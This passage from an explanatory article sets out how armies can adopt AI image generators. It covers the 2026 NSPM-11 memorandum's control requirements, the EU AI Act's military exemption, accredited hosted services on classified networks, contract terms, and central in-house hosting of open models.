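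None of this bans open models, and the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 tells defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. It also requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A checkpoint on the army's own disk meets this requirement for companies, but an extension that updates itself from the internet would not meet it for adversaries, because anyone who took over the developer's account could change the system. The memorandum also called for baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods within 120 days, both for internal review before publication.

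An item in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* directs the Pentagon to brief the committee on how the Pentagon uses open-weight AI and its plans to expand that use.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which it leaves to governments. If a ministry later uses the same system for a civilian task, such as disaster relief, the Act can apply to that use. A commercial service sold to the public remains under the Act even if an army is also a customer. Switzerland, where Meier works, is outside the EU and has to make its own rules in any case.

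### Using an accredited hosted service

An army that finds these measures too much work for a few illustrations can instead use a hosted service that its security authorities have approved for a given level of secrecy. In the United States, such a service needs an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that its remaining risks are acceptable. The 2025 defence law adds mandatory deadlines for officials who handle these authorisations for cloud services, so approval may become faster.

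Hosted AI is now available on classified networks too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, but it does not mention image generators.

The provider maintains the model files and software, keeps its customers' data separate and watches for break-ins. The army still has to decide who gets an account and what users may enter, and to review the pictures. It also needs a plan for an outage or a cancelled contract.

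The contract should state who does what, because each side may otherwise assume the other is handling a problem. The agencies suggest terms that restrict the use of the customer's data for training, keep its systems separate in the cloud, grant a right to audit and require continuity of service. NSPM-11 also requires government approval before a provider makes a material change. This protects an army from unwelcome new restrictions, but it could delay a useful fix that changes how the model behaves.

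An accredited provider can still make mistakes, and some of the army's reasons for avoiding hosted services remain, such as the need to work without a connection. As a compromise, the army's own computing service can host an open model for all units. One trained team then checks the files and installs the updates, and soldiers log in to use the generator without installing anything. The prompts stay inside the force, but they all pass through one server, so the team has to guard it carefully.
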